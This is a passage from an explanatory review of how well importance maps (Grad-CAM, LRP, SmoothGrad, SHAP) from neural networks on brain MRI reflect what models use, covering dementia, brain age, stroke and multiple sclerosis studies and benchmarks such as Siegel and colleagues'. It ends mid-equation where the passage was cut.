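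Importance maps follow no fixed colour convention. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which deals with microscope slides, used red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it. The 2017 retinal map used green for positive values and red for negative ones. In one illustration by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence for "cat" in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks it in the occlusion panels. Without a legend, the neurologist looking at two red patches in the temporal lobes can't be sure whether they made her patient's brain look older or younger.

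## What have importance maps shown in dementia, brain ageing and stroke?

Most published importance maps for Alzheimer's disease highlight the hippocampus and the areas around it. Maps for brain age tend to highlight the ventricles and regions that shrink with age. Neurologists would expect these findings, and they can already measure hippocampal volume with ordinary software. A map is useful to them if it adds information beyond the risk score and those measurements, and if it holds for an individual patient as well as for the average of several hundred. Only a few studies have tested this, and the gains so far are small.

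### Maps of Alzheimer's disease

In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 663 MRI scans to separate people with Alzheimer's dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. They tested it on 1,655 people from three other groups and drew LRP maps of its decisions. People with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there on the maps, with a correlation of −0.87 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

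This suggests that the network responds to shrinkage of the hippocampus, though LRP later failed some tests on MRI scans. It also means that a doctor who knows the hippocampal volume can predict most of the colour. The network did not diagnose much better than the volume alone. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. For Alzheimer's dementia in the three groups, hippocampal volume had AUCs of 0.917, 0.927 and 0.943, and the network had 0.913, 0.950 and 0.953. The average maps closely resembled standard statistical maps of where patients have lost grey matter, which researchers can make without a neural network.

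Dyrba and colleagues also tested the model by altering one healthy person's scan. They halved the grey matter inside a three-centimetre cube and moved the cube across the brain. The predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease rose most when the cube overlapped the regions that the LRP maps highlighted. This is better evidence that the maps show what drives the model's prediction than a plausible-looking map alone, although it comes from a single brain.

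Martin and colleagues compared eleven explanation methods on convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how they relate to each other. The 81% and 67% accuracies came from networks that combined three slices of the brain, one in each direction. The maps came from simpler networks that each saw a single slice, the best of which reached 79% for diagnosis and 64% for prognosis.

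The average map for everyone the model labelled as having Alzheimer's disease highlighted the hippocampus, the ventricles, the corpus callosum (the bridge between the two halves of the brain) and the cingulate gyrus (a fold above that bridge). That average includes healthy people the model misdiagnosed, so it reflects how the model identifies Alzheimer's disease rather than the disease itself.

The researchers then measured how far the two networks' maps overlapped in the most important tenth of each image, using the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On coronal slices, which cut the head from ear to ear and show the hippocampi well, simple gradient maps scored 0.64. LIME, a method that hides random combinations of patches and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.67. Grad-CAM maps generally overlapped little. On sagittal slices, which run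 from front to back, maps from every method had almost no overlap. The middle sagittal slice doesn't pass through the hippocampi, so no map of those networks could have highlighted them.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the networks may differ because many regions shrink together in dementia, so different combinations of regions can support the same prediction. If so, a neurologist can't conclude much from a region the map doesn't highlight, because another network of similar accuracy might have used it. Martin and colleagues also take the similarity between the gradient-based maps as support for the regions highlighted, but this support is fairly weak because those methods use mostly the same arithmetic and could share the same errors.

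### What does agreement with anatomy prove?

Researchers often cite importance maps that highlight brain regions already linked to a disease as evidence that a model is sound. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) reports that the average maps for its Alzheimer's diagnosis model concentrated on the hippocampus and nearby structures, and concludes that the model's decisions are "anchored in anatomically plausible and disease-consistent patterns". In *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how far maps from LRP, Integrated Gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM overlapped with a map of Alzheimer's changes pooled from many earlier studies, which they treated as the ground truth.

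A sound model with a faithful map would probably produce such agreement. Unfortunately, so would several other things.

A model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease may partly learn to recognise age. In Martin and colleagues' training data, the patients with Alzheimer's averaged 73.5 years and the healthy people 68.3, and the healthy group also contained more women. Ventricles grow with age, so a network would highlight them whether it relied on signs of age or signs of disease. The researchers acknowledge this, but add that the same regions would likely appear even if the groups had matched.

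A map can also look anatomical because of the method used to draw it. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, point out that even untrained networks can produce maps that follow strong contrasts in the image. On a T1-weighted scan, one of the strongest contrasts is the border between dark fluid and brighter tissue, and the ventricles have a long border of this kind.

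Third, the model may rely on traces left by image processing. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports this for software that removes the skull from the images before training.

The dementia literature is also so large that researchers can find a paper to support almost any region. In *Imaging-genetics-based dementia risk prediction using deep survival neural networks*, the five regions with the highest average Grad-CAM values were the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens, the putamen, the hippocampus and the subcallosal area. The amygdala and hippocampus are standard findings in dementia. For the accumbens and putamen, the researchers cite an earlier study in which their volumes mattered in combination with a gene variant. The link may well be real, but if this kind of support is enough, it is hard to say which regions would have counted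 as a failure.

Agreement helps rule out some gross faults. Most of Martin and colleagues' maps had their strongest colour inside the brain, which makes it less likely that the networks depended mainly on the skull. But a faithful map can also fail the comparison, because a network could diagnose Alzheimer's disease from the hippocampus alone, and its map would then match a map of the whole disease rather badly.

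### Does a map improve the forecast?

If the map contains information that the score leaves out, adding the map to the score should improve predictions. Martin and colleagues tested this in people with mild cognitive impairment, using a separate model to predict who would progress to dementia. They trained this model on 164 people and tested it on 56, of whom 31 progressed. They summarised each person's map as its average value over the brain.

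The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the people who progress with fewer false alarms. Guessing would score about 55% here.

| Information used | Precision-recall area | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, gene variant, cognitive test | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| The same, plus the map's average value | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| The same, plus the network's score | 84.4% | 75.5% |
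| The same, plus both | 86.1% | 76.6% |

Any number that reflected the scan might have produced the improvement in the second row, because the first row contains nothing from the scan. The last two rows are a better test of the map, which adds 1.7 points to one measure and 1.1 points to balanced accuracy. In a group of 56, the gain in balanced accuracy amounts to less than one extra patient classified correctly. Even these gains probably overstate the benefit, because the table shows the best results from many pairings of network and explanation method, and some of the other pairings made predictions worse.

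Averaging over the whole brain also discards location. The researchers scaled each map to its own highest value, so the average mostly measures how widely the colour spreads. It may be a useful statistic, but it doesn't test whether red in the hippocampus predicts a different outcome for a patient than red in the frontal lobe.

The most encouraging result for maps of individual patients comes from *Constructing Personalized Characterizations of Structural Brain Aberrations in Patients With Dementia* (Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a network to distinguish people with dementia from healthy people and drew an LRP map for each person. They then applied the network to people with mild cognitive impairment whom researchers had followed over time. They reported that the spatial detail in the maps complemented the network's score in forecasting who would develop dementia.

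The weaknesses that later tests found in LRP apply here too. A map can also improve a forecast without being a faithful explanation, because the program computes it from the scan and the map retains some of the anatomical information. In the study by Dyrba and colleagues, hippocampal relevance was nearly a second measurement of hippocampal volume. To show that the explanation itself helps, researchers would have to compare the score plus the map with the score plus ordinary regional volumes.

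The dementia-risk study that used Grad-CAM compared its neural network with standard measurements. It used data from 3,521 people in the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch population study, of whom 258 developed dementia over an average of almost eight years. The researchers scored each model by its C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two people, the model gives the higher risk to the one who develops dementia sooner. A model using only age, sex and genes scored 0.85. Adding the whole MRI scan through the neural network raised this to 0.88. Adding a few standard measurements instead, such as brain and hippocampus volumes and signs of damaged blood vessels, raised it to 0.89, and adding both raised it to 0.90.

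The network's internal image features therefore captured a little information that the standard measurements missed, and the resulting gain was somewhat larger in an outside group of American volunteers (0.69 against 0.66). The Grad-CAM map, which was an average over all the test scans, played no part in the forecast.

Maps might be more useful for questions that a single risk score doesn't answer, such as which kind of dementia a patient has. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* used SHAP to draw separate maps for Alzheimer's disease and for other dementias. These maps were also group averages.

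### Brain age

Hofmann and colleagues investigated what the coloured voxels in a brain-age map correspond to in the tissue by comparing each region's relevance with a conventional measurement of that region. They used LRP maps from 1,855 adults in Leipzig, aged 18 to 82, and networks whose age estimates were off by a little over four years on average.

The right lateral ventricle had the strongest correlation, 0.69. People with larger ventricles had more relevance there, which pushed the predicted age up. Relevance also rose as cortex became thinner in 42 of 68 regions, but the average correlation among these was only −0.20, so thickness accounted for about 4% of the variation in relevance in a typical region. In the cerebellum, at the back of the head, relevance had a correlation of −0.52 with grey matter volume. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked age less strongly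 to the volume of the cerebellum than to that of the hippocampus. The finding may be a lead for research on ageing, but a doctor could do little with it yet.

Age itself could produce part of this pattern. LRP values add up to the predicted age, so they total more for a typical 80-year-old than for a typical 30-year-old. The 80-year-old also has larger ventricles and thinner cortex. Even a method that spread the predicted years evenly over the brain would therefore produce similar correlations.

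Comparing voxels within one person's brain avoids this problem. Hofmann and colleagues did this for perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels that become more visible with age. On T1-weighted scans, these spaces had no more relevance than the rest of the brain, even after the researchers widened the outlines to include their edges. On FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that makes many lesions appear bright, they had more relevance than the brain's average but no more than other voxels that raised the predicted age. The same team had earlier found that white matter hyperintensities, bright patches linked to damaged small vessels, had more relevance than even those other voxels.

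A neurologist might therefore see no colour on the map over tissue that has visibly aged. Hofmann and colleagues also expected some noise in any single map, and used group statistics to average it out.

Other researchers apply SHAP to measurements of brain regions. Darekar, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally mapping multivariate regional brain age and clinical severity patterns*, predicted brain age from regional volumes in 668 people aged 55 to 91. They first tested the method on 187 partly simulated cases in which they had altered certain regions, and SHAP identified all the altered regions as key predictors. This was a proper test because the correct answer was known, though simulated damage is more clear-cut than disease. In the real data, each person's SHAP values were associated with the severity of their symptoms.

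In *Multivariate Whole Brain‐Cognitive‐Clinical Severity Mapping in Alzheimer's Disease Continuum using Explainable AI*, Murad, Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to predict scores on a short cognitive test from brain volumes. They report a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual scores, higher than the 0.94 in their simulated data. The abstract doesn't state whether the 0.96 comes from people the model had never seen. If it does, the result would be remarkable, since people with similar brains can perform quite differently.

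In models like these, SHAP can show which of a patient's small regions affected the score, but it cannot add anatomical information beyond the volumes. The association between SHAP values and symptoms is less informative, because shrinkage itself is associated with worse symptoms. Neither abstract reports whether SHAP values were more closely associated with severity than the volumes were.

The rankings also change from study to study. *Biological brain age prediction using machine learning on structural neuroimaging data* used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found high importance values for the amygdala, nucleus accumbens, ventricles and insula, among others. *Regional Brain Aging Disparity Index*, also using UK Biobank, identified the thalamus and hippocampus as the main regions. *Prediction of Chronological Age in Healthy Elderly Subjects with Machine Learning*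 ranked the ratio of brain volume to skull volume first and the hippocampi next.

Different models and measurements could explain much of this, but *Brain Age Prediction* applied the same set of models to three collections of scans and still found that different regions contributed most to the gap between predicted and true age. The total volume inside the skull ranked near the top in all three. It hardly changes in adult life, so the models presumably used it to judge whether other structures were small for that person's head. A doctor who saw it near the top of a list of "ageing" features could easily mistake it for a sign of ageing.

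The *Regional Brain Aging Disparity Index* sensibly addresses one of these difficulties by comparing a person's regional Shapley values with standard values from healthy people. A region therefore stands out only when its contribution is unusual.

### Stroke

*Interpretable Multimodal MRI–Clinical Fusion for Functional Outcome Prediction after Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Raeisadigh, Müller and Hedjoudje, 2026) used data from 66 patients to predict who would have no significant disability three months after a stroke. Clinical information alone, including age and a bedside score of stroke severity, gave an AUC of 0.899. Features that a neural network extracted from FLAIR scans gave 0.719 on their own. Combining the two with measurements of the lesion from another type of MRI raised the AUC to 0.948.

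Adding either the lesion measurements (0.890) or the FLAIR features (0.889) to the clinical model did not improve it. Only adding both did, and this combination scored highest of the many that the team tried on the same 66 people. The clinical model alone still classified more patients correctly than the combined model (84.5% against 80.2%). With so few cases, the gain could easily shrink or vanish, and Raeisadigh and colleagues call for testing on outside patients.

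Their coloured pictures are activation maps, which show where one learned pattern responded in the image, not how much each place contributed to the forecast. In the patients illustrated, the colour overlapped bright areas on the FLAIR scan that a radiologist would see anyway. The researchers warn against treating the maps as outlines of lesions or as evidence that the highlighted areas cause the outcome.

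### One patient's map

The strongest argument for showing a doctor the map is that two patients may have the same score for different reasons. For example, Böhle and colleagues' network gave two patients scores above 90% for Alzheimer's disease. In one, the LRP map highlighted the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. In the other, it highlighted mainly frontal areas and part of the upper temporal lobe. The researchers suggest that such maps could serve as "individual fingerprints" in diagnosis.

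If the maps are right, a neurologist can learn something from them that the score does not show. Alzheimer's disease does affect people's brains in different patterns. But Böhle and colleagues chose these two patients because their maps differed most among the confidently diagnosed patients, and noise would also be most visible in such an extreme pair. Martin and colleagues note that researchers can compare a group's map with known disease regions, but have no comparable reference for an individual's map.

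One partial check is to retrain the model and see whether the map changes. Dyrba and colleagues trained ten versions of their network on overlapping sets of scans. The correlation between hippocampal relevance and volume ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across versions, so a patient's map could depend considerably on which version the clinic installed. Rahman and colleagues describe a brain-age study using regional measurements, in which SHAP values stayed more consistent than LIME values when the training data changed.

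Published examples of single patients are rarely conclusive. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) shows maps made with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, for one representative person per diagnosis in each of two research collections. The maps changed along with the predictions, several of which were wrong. According to the paper, a few representative cases are not enough to measure how stable the maps are.

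A more direct check is to scan the same person again. In the Rotterdam research, risk scores from two scans taken close together had an agreement of 0.973, where 1 is complete agreement. But the score can stay stable even if the contributions of individual regions change.

*How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) tested whether importance rankings for networks of brain regions were repeatable in 74 people. It used functional MRI, which records changes in brain activity and is generally noisier than a structural scan. The researchers removed one network at a time from the model's input and ranked the networks by their effect on each person's predicted cognition. Rankings from two halves of one scanning session agreed better than rankings from separate visits, so a check within a single session overestimated how repeatable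 a person's ranking was.

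## Do the highlighted regions match what the model used?

The brains of people with multiple sclerosis often look old for their age. Siegel and colleagues trained a neural network to predict age from FLAIR scans, then used several explanation methods to find which features made it predict an older age for these patients. They compared 142 patients with healthy people matched on age, sex, education, income and genetic background. One of the methods, guided backpropagation, is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The area around the ventricles was more important in patients than in healthy people on the guided backpropagation, LRP and Grad-CAM maps, but less important on the SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient maps. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from a different random starting point.

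Both multiple sclerosis and ageing enlarge the ventricles. The LRP maps imply that the network uses this enlargement as a sign of age, while the SmoothGrad maps imply that it has learned to discount the enlargement in these patients. Siegel and colleagues think the latter could happen if some people in the training data had undiagnosed disease, and they conclude that the two accounts cannot both be true. The maps might still be reconciled, because SmoothGrad measures slopes and could miss ventricles so large that further enlargement no longer changes the score. But DeepLift, which compares each scan with a reference scan, should still detect such ventricles, and its maps agreed with SmoothGrad's.

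Maps can also differ because the models differ. In *Do Pre-processing and Augmentation Help Explainability?* (2022), a brain-age study with 1,452 scans, the highlighted structures changed substantially when the researchers changed how they prepared the training data. Each of those maps could have correctly shown what its own model used. The multiple sclerosis maps all came from the same model, so at least some of them must be misleading.

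A neurologist could not tell which ones by looking, since both accounts make medical sense. A strange map can also be accurate. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) shows average Grad-CAM maps for five models, and one of the better-performing models had a strong hotspot at one side edge of the image on nearly every type of scan. The researchers suspect the model used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis for reasons other than disease. The hotspot could equally be a fault of Grad-CAM, and the map would look the same either way. To tell whether a map is wrong or accurately shows a flawed model, researchers need a case in which they already know what the model used.

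### Scrambling the model

The best-known early test avoids this problem by checking only whether a map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and redrew the map at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They point out that a map that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

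Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's layers were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On a brain scan, an edge detector would trace the ventricles and the folds of the cortex clearly.

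Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird in one test photograph remained visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized much of the network, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which leaves traces of the photograph in the map. The rankings of pixels before and after randomization stayed similar if the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but if they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Much of the maps' information about the model was therefore in the signs, which many brain studies discard before drawing the map.

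*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. When the researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test too.

A map can also pass a randomisation test, by changing when the model changes, and still highlight the wrong place. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) trained six networks to classify brain tumours on a collection of 7,216 MRI images. The maps passed a randomisation test but matched the tumours that experts had outlined poorly. The mismatch doesn't prove that the maps misrepresent what the networks used. Almost all the tumour-free images came from one source, so the networks may have relied partly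 on the look of that source instead of on the tumour.

### Planting a lesion

Researchers who add the evidence to an image themselves know which regions a map should highlight. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, added two small round artificial lesions to slices of healthy brains and trained a network to distinguish them from slices without lesions, which it did with 94% accuracy. They also placed identical lesions on computer-generated noise, where accuracy was 98%.

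Plain gradient maps highlighted the lesions fairly well on both backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule did well on brain slices but less well on noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. Because the lesions were identical, the background alone must have caused the difference in performance between brain slices and noise, so a method that works on one kind of image may fail on another.

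On slices without lesions, the gradient map, the basic LRP map and one other method's map showed spots that looked like lesions. This is the most awkward result for a clinic, because a doctor would read the spots as lesions. They may not be pure error, since a network has to evaluate anything that resembles a lesion before it can rule one out.

Budding and colleagues could score maps only for images that contained a lesion. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, avoided this limit by adding lesions to every image and having the network decide whether they were round or irregular. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which reuses the images, describes three to five lesions per slice on scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Every pixel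 of a lesion counts as correct, which slightly overrates some maps and underrates others, because a lesion's shape shows at its edge and a faithful map might leave the middle blank.

A drawback of all these tests is that the lesions are fake. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) includes a test in which the researchers brightened the hippocampus in half of the images. This gives a known correct answer in the right part of the brain, but Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and detecting shrinkage is a different task from detecting extra brightness. Siegel and colleagues object to the whole approach because, once researchers alter the scans, the network learns to detect the alteration.

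### Changing the question instead of the scan

Siegel and colleagues used unaltered scans and changed what the network had to predict. They needed a quantity that a network could predict only by using one known region.

The volume of the left hippocampus is a poor target for testing importance maps because a network could estimate it partly from other parts of the brain. People with large brains tend to have large hippocampi, and older people tend to have small hippocampi and large ventricles. If the map highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the method had failed or had correctly shown that the network used them.

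So the researchers removed the part of the volume that the rest of the brain can predict. They took 99 standard measurements of deep brain structures, left out those of the hippocampus, and condensed the others into principal components, combinations of measurements that capture what varies together across people. (For regions of the cortex they started from 444 cortical measurements.) They then used regression to predict the hippocampal volume $y$ from the first $K$ components and kept only the difference:

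$$y_{\text{corrected}}=y-\Bigl(b_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k\,PC_k\Bigr)$$

For example, if a woman's hippocampus measures 3.0 cubic centimetres and the value predicted from the rest of her brain is 3.4, her corrected value is −0.4. Of the voxels that correlated significantly with left hippocampal volume, only 11% lay in or around the left hippocampus before the correction, compared with 90% afterwards. The researchers chose $K$, the number of components, by eye to confine the correlations to the region as well as possible, and their choices ranged from 15 to 425.

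They made ten such targets, covering the volume, brightness, thickness or surface area of different structures. To check these targets, they blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for.

| Corrected target | Whole scan | Region blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 |
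| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The caudate and pallidum lie deep in the brain, and the short insular gyrus is a small fold of cortex hidden at its side. The check worked except for the brain stem. It is less clear how precisely the check locates the region, because the blanked area extends 20 millimetres beyond the region's outline in the description of the method but 2 millimetres in the appendix. A 20-millimetre margin would include a good deal of tissue around the hippocampus.

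Three further tests come closer to clinical use. For the first, the researchers invented two diseases. A person "had" one disease if, after correction, the surface area of their gyrus rectus, a fold at the bottom of the frontal lobe, was large and their caudate was small. The other combined a thick postcentral gyrus, a fold near the top of the brain, with a small hippocampus. A correct map for either disease had to highlight two separate regions. The networks were right 83% and 80% of the time, modestly better than the roughly 75% they would have achieved by calling everyone healthy.

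Next, they trained a network to predict the total volume of a person's white matter hyperintensities from FLAIR scans, which it did very well (R² = 0.93). Software had already outlined each person's lesions, so the researchers could compare each map with that person's lesions. It is less certain here which regions the network should have used, because the researchers did not correct this target and the network could have estimated some of the total from other features that accompany the lesions.

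The researchers tested brain age last, and only as a plausibility check, because nobody knows which regions a brain-age network should use. They counted how many of a map's top 17 regions were also among 17 regions that an earlier analysis had linked to ageing. A high count is the same kind of evidence as a map that highlights the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, and it has the same weaknesses.

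### What the maps got right and wrong

The main measure was relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the correct region:

$$\text{RMA}=\frac{\text{importance inside the region}}{\text{importance in the whole map}}$$

If a network has to estimate hippocampal volume, and 60 of the 200 units of importance in its map are in the hippocampus, the map scores 30%. Siegel and colleagues computed this score on only the strongest 1% of voxels, so a good score applies to those voxels and not to the map's fainter colour.

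SmoothGrad did statistically significantly better on this measure than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. The published colour chart shows how the methods rank but not how much they differ, because it scales the colours in each row so that the best method is always darkest and the worst lightest.

The true-positive rate is the share of people for whom the correct region was among the top three in their map. The false-positive rate is the share whose map had strong colour more than two centimetres from the correct region, where "strong" means above the 99th percentile of the values within that distance. The ranges for LRP cover four common sets of rules.

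| Corrected target | Found by Grad-CAM | Found by SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
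| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

The hippocampus row matters most in a memory clinic. These networks could not perform their task without the hippocampus, yet Grad-CAM ranked it among the top three regions in only 6% of people. If the neurologist's software used Grad-CAM and showed no red over the hippocampus, she could conclude almost nothing from that.

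Taking the Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, did not solve the problem. Moving one step earlier raised the rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate from 84% to 8%. A developer who chose the layer based on the hippocampus alone would have made the maps worse for the caudate.

LRP produced colour in places that should have had little. Much of it formed patterns on both sides of the brain, which a doctor could easily mistake for a widespread disease process. Two of the four rule sets rely mainly on the positive-only rule (β = 0) that Böhle and colleagues favoured for Alzheimer's disease. One of these gave the worst result for the hippocampus, 72%. This is a good reason not to rely on the details of the two patients' "fingerprints" in their study, though it doesn't show that the fingerprints were wrong, since they trained a different network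 for a different task.

More than one in five of SmoothGrad's maps for the postcentral gyrus had strong colour outside that region. SmoothGrad was the best method for locating white matter lesions, though Siegel and colleagues concede that its lesion maps for individual people can be less sharp than its maps of simpler targets.

### Why methods that work on photographs fail on brains

Grad-CAM and LRP became popular because they do well on photographs. Siegel and colleagues confirmed this using 7,769 outlines of objects in photographs and a two-dimensional version of the same network. On these photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM had high relevance mass accuracy and SmoothGrad was comparatively weak, whereas the order was reversed on brain scans.

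In the brain tests, the researchers had shown that the network needed the region, but in the photograph tests they assumed that it used the object. The network might recognise a boat partly from the water around it. Some of LRP's success could therefore come from outlining objects well. That would support the researchers' own explanation that years of tuning on photographs have favoured methods that trace objects.

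A suspected reason Grad-CAM can miss lesions is that it relies on the network's last layers. In a photograph, edges combine into shapes and shapes into a dog, so the last layers hold something that corresponds to the dog. A white matter lesion is only a cluster of unusually bright voxels, so the network may detect it in its early layers and have nothing in its last layers that shows where it is.

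For LRP, they offer three explanations. The usual rules may pull importance towards sharp boundaries, such as the one between fluid and tissue around the ventricles. The rules also reduce or discard negative contributions. This does little harm when detecting a cat in a picture, but a volume estimate depends equally on evidence that lowers it and evidence that raises it. Finally, a few extremely bright voxels may attract importance just because their values are large.

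Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but a comparison of the rule sets fits the idea that extreme brightness causes some of the false positives. The four rule sets form two pairs, and within each pair only the rule for the first layer differs. One version takes account of voxel brightness in that layer, while the other spreads importance evenly over a neuron's inputs. The even version had fewer false positives for all eight targets in both pairs, though many remained. For the hippocampus, the rate fell from 68% to 41% in one pair and from 72% to 44% in the other.

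The strong performance of Input × Gradient in the brain tests also supports repairing LRP instead of dropping it, because Input × Gradient amounts to LRP with only the basic rule. Budding and colleagues had already seen the basic rule do well on MRI slices. Siegel and colleagues therefore blame the rule sets that developers adopted for photographs, not the principle of passing the score back through the network.

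For the multiple sclerosis patients, this evidence favours the maps that give the ventricles less importance. It doesn't prove those maps correct, because SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient use related calculations, and nobody knows how the age network used the ventricles.

### Could the LRP maps have been right?

Colour outside the target region isn't necessarily an error. The blanking check shows that the network needs the hippocampus, but it doesn't show that the network uses nothing else.

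Two people can both have a hippocampus that measures 3.0 cubic centimetres. If the rest of the brain predicts 3.4 for one and 2.8 for the other, the correct answers, measured minus predicted volume, are −0.4 and +0.2. A network can tell them apart only if it also uses the rest of the brain. Blanking out the hippocampus makes the other regions useless, because the correction has removed everything those regions could predict alone. The blanking check would therefore give the same result whether or not the network had been using them. Statisticians call such inputs suppressors, and a faithful map should give them some importance.

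Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, but reply that helper regions are a technical matter and that in medicine a method should prioritize the regions directly related to the target. A doctor might well agree, but a test that follows this priority no longer measures faithfulness alone, because a method scores better for leaving out part of what the model used.

The objection doesn't defend Grad-CAM, because a map that fails to rank the hippocampus highly when the network needs it is wrong by either standard. It is less clear whether LRP is wrong. The edges of the ventricles might be an efficient way for a network to judge how much a brain has shrunk overall, in which case some of the colour there would be justified. It is harder to believe that the colour should be so strong so often, and that it should appear in nearly everyone when the network is predicting the thickness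 of a small fold of cortex. A direct test would be to alter the ventricles slightly, leave the hippocampus unchanged and measure how much the prediction changes.

### How far the result extends

Siegel and colleagues repeated their main tests on a second kind of convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and found the same pattern. They did not test vision transformers, which many newer models use. All the scans came from UK Biobank, which uses a standard scanner and protocol, whereas the Amsterdam memory clinic alone had eight scanners. A corrected volume is also an abstract quantity that no doctor uses, so a method that locates it may still fail on a dementia score that draws on dozens of regions.

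The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Stefan Haufe and Kerstin Ritter co-wrote the artificial-lesion studies by Budding and Oliveira, as well as the benchmark by Siegel and colleagues. Haufe also co-wrote *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with results unfavorable to LRP and Integrated Gradients.

That study revisits one of LRP's best-known successes, a map that appeared to show that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, and the network learned to use it. Its AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Other networks were trained on pictures with the watermark equally common on both animals, or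 with no watermark.

All five methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark for all these networks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance fell on that area, while whether the network had learned to use it as a clue explained at most 3%. The map of the horse network may therefore have been correct by luck, since it would have shown the watermark even if the network had not used it.

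The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. The networks that had never seen a watermark did worse on watermarked pictures, with AUC dropping from 0.90 to 0.85 in the hardest case, so the watermark did affect their output and the maps were right to highlight it to some extent. The researchers also ignored the plus and minus signs in the maps, where Adebayo and colleagues had found much of the information about the model. They did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

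As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated or rebutted Siegel and colleagues' benchmark. *Signal or noise?* (2026) takes a similar position on maps of heart tracings and calls for checks designed for each task. A project listed by the University of Tübingen, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, is due to extend the brain benchmark to more kinds of network and to clinically relevant patterns by the end of 2028.

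## Does a faithful map show where the disease is?

A faithful map does not reliably show where the disease is. It shows which regions the model used, but a model can predict disease well while leaving out some diseased tissue or using some healthy tissue, so the map can still mislead a neurologist about her patient. The model may use a healthy region to interpret a diseased one, or leave out a diseased region because another holds the same information. It may also respond to some trace of the scanner that happens to correlate with the diagnosis.

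### Healthy regions that sharpen the score

Disease shrinks the hippocampus, but healthy people also differ in how large theirs is, so a single measurement is hard to interpret. In an invented example, hippocampal volume depends on two things:

$$V=3.5+0.3R-0.6D$$

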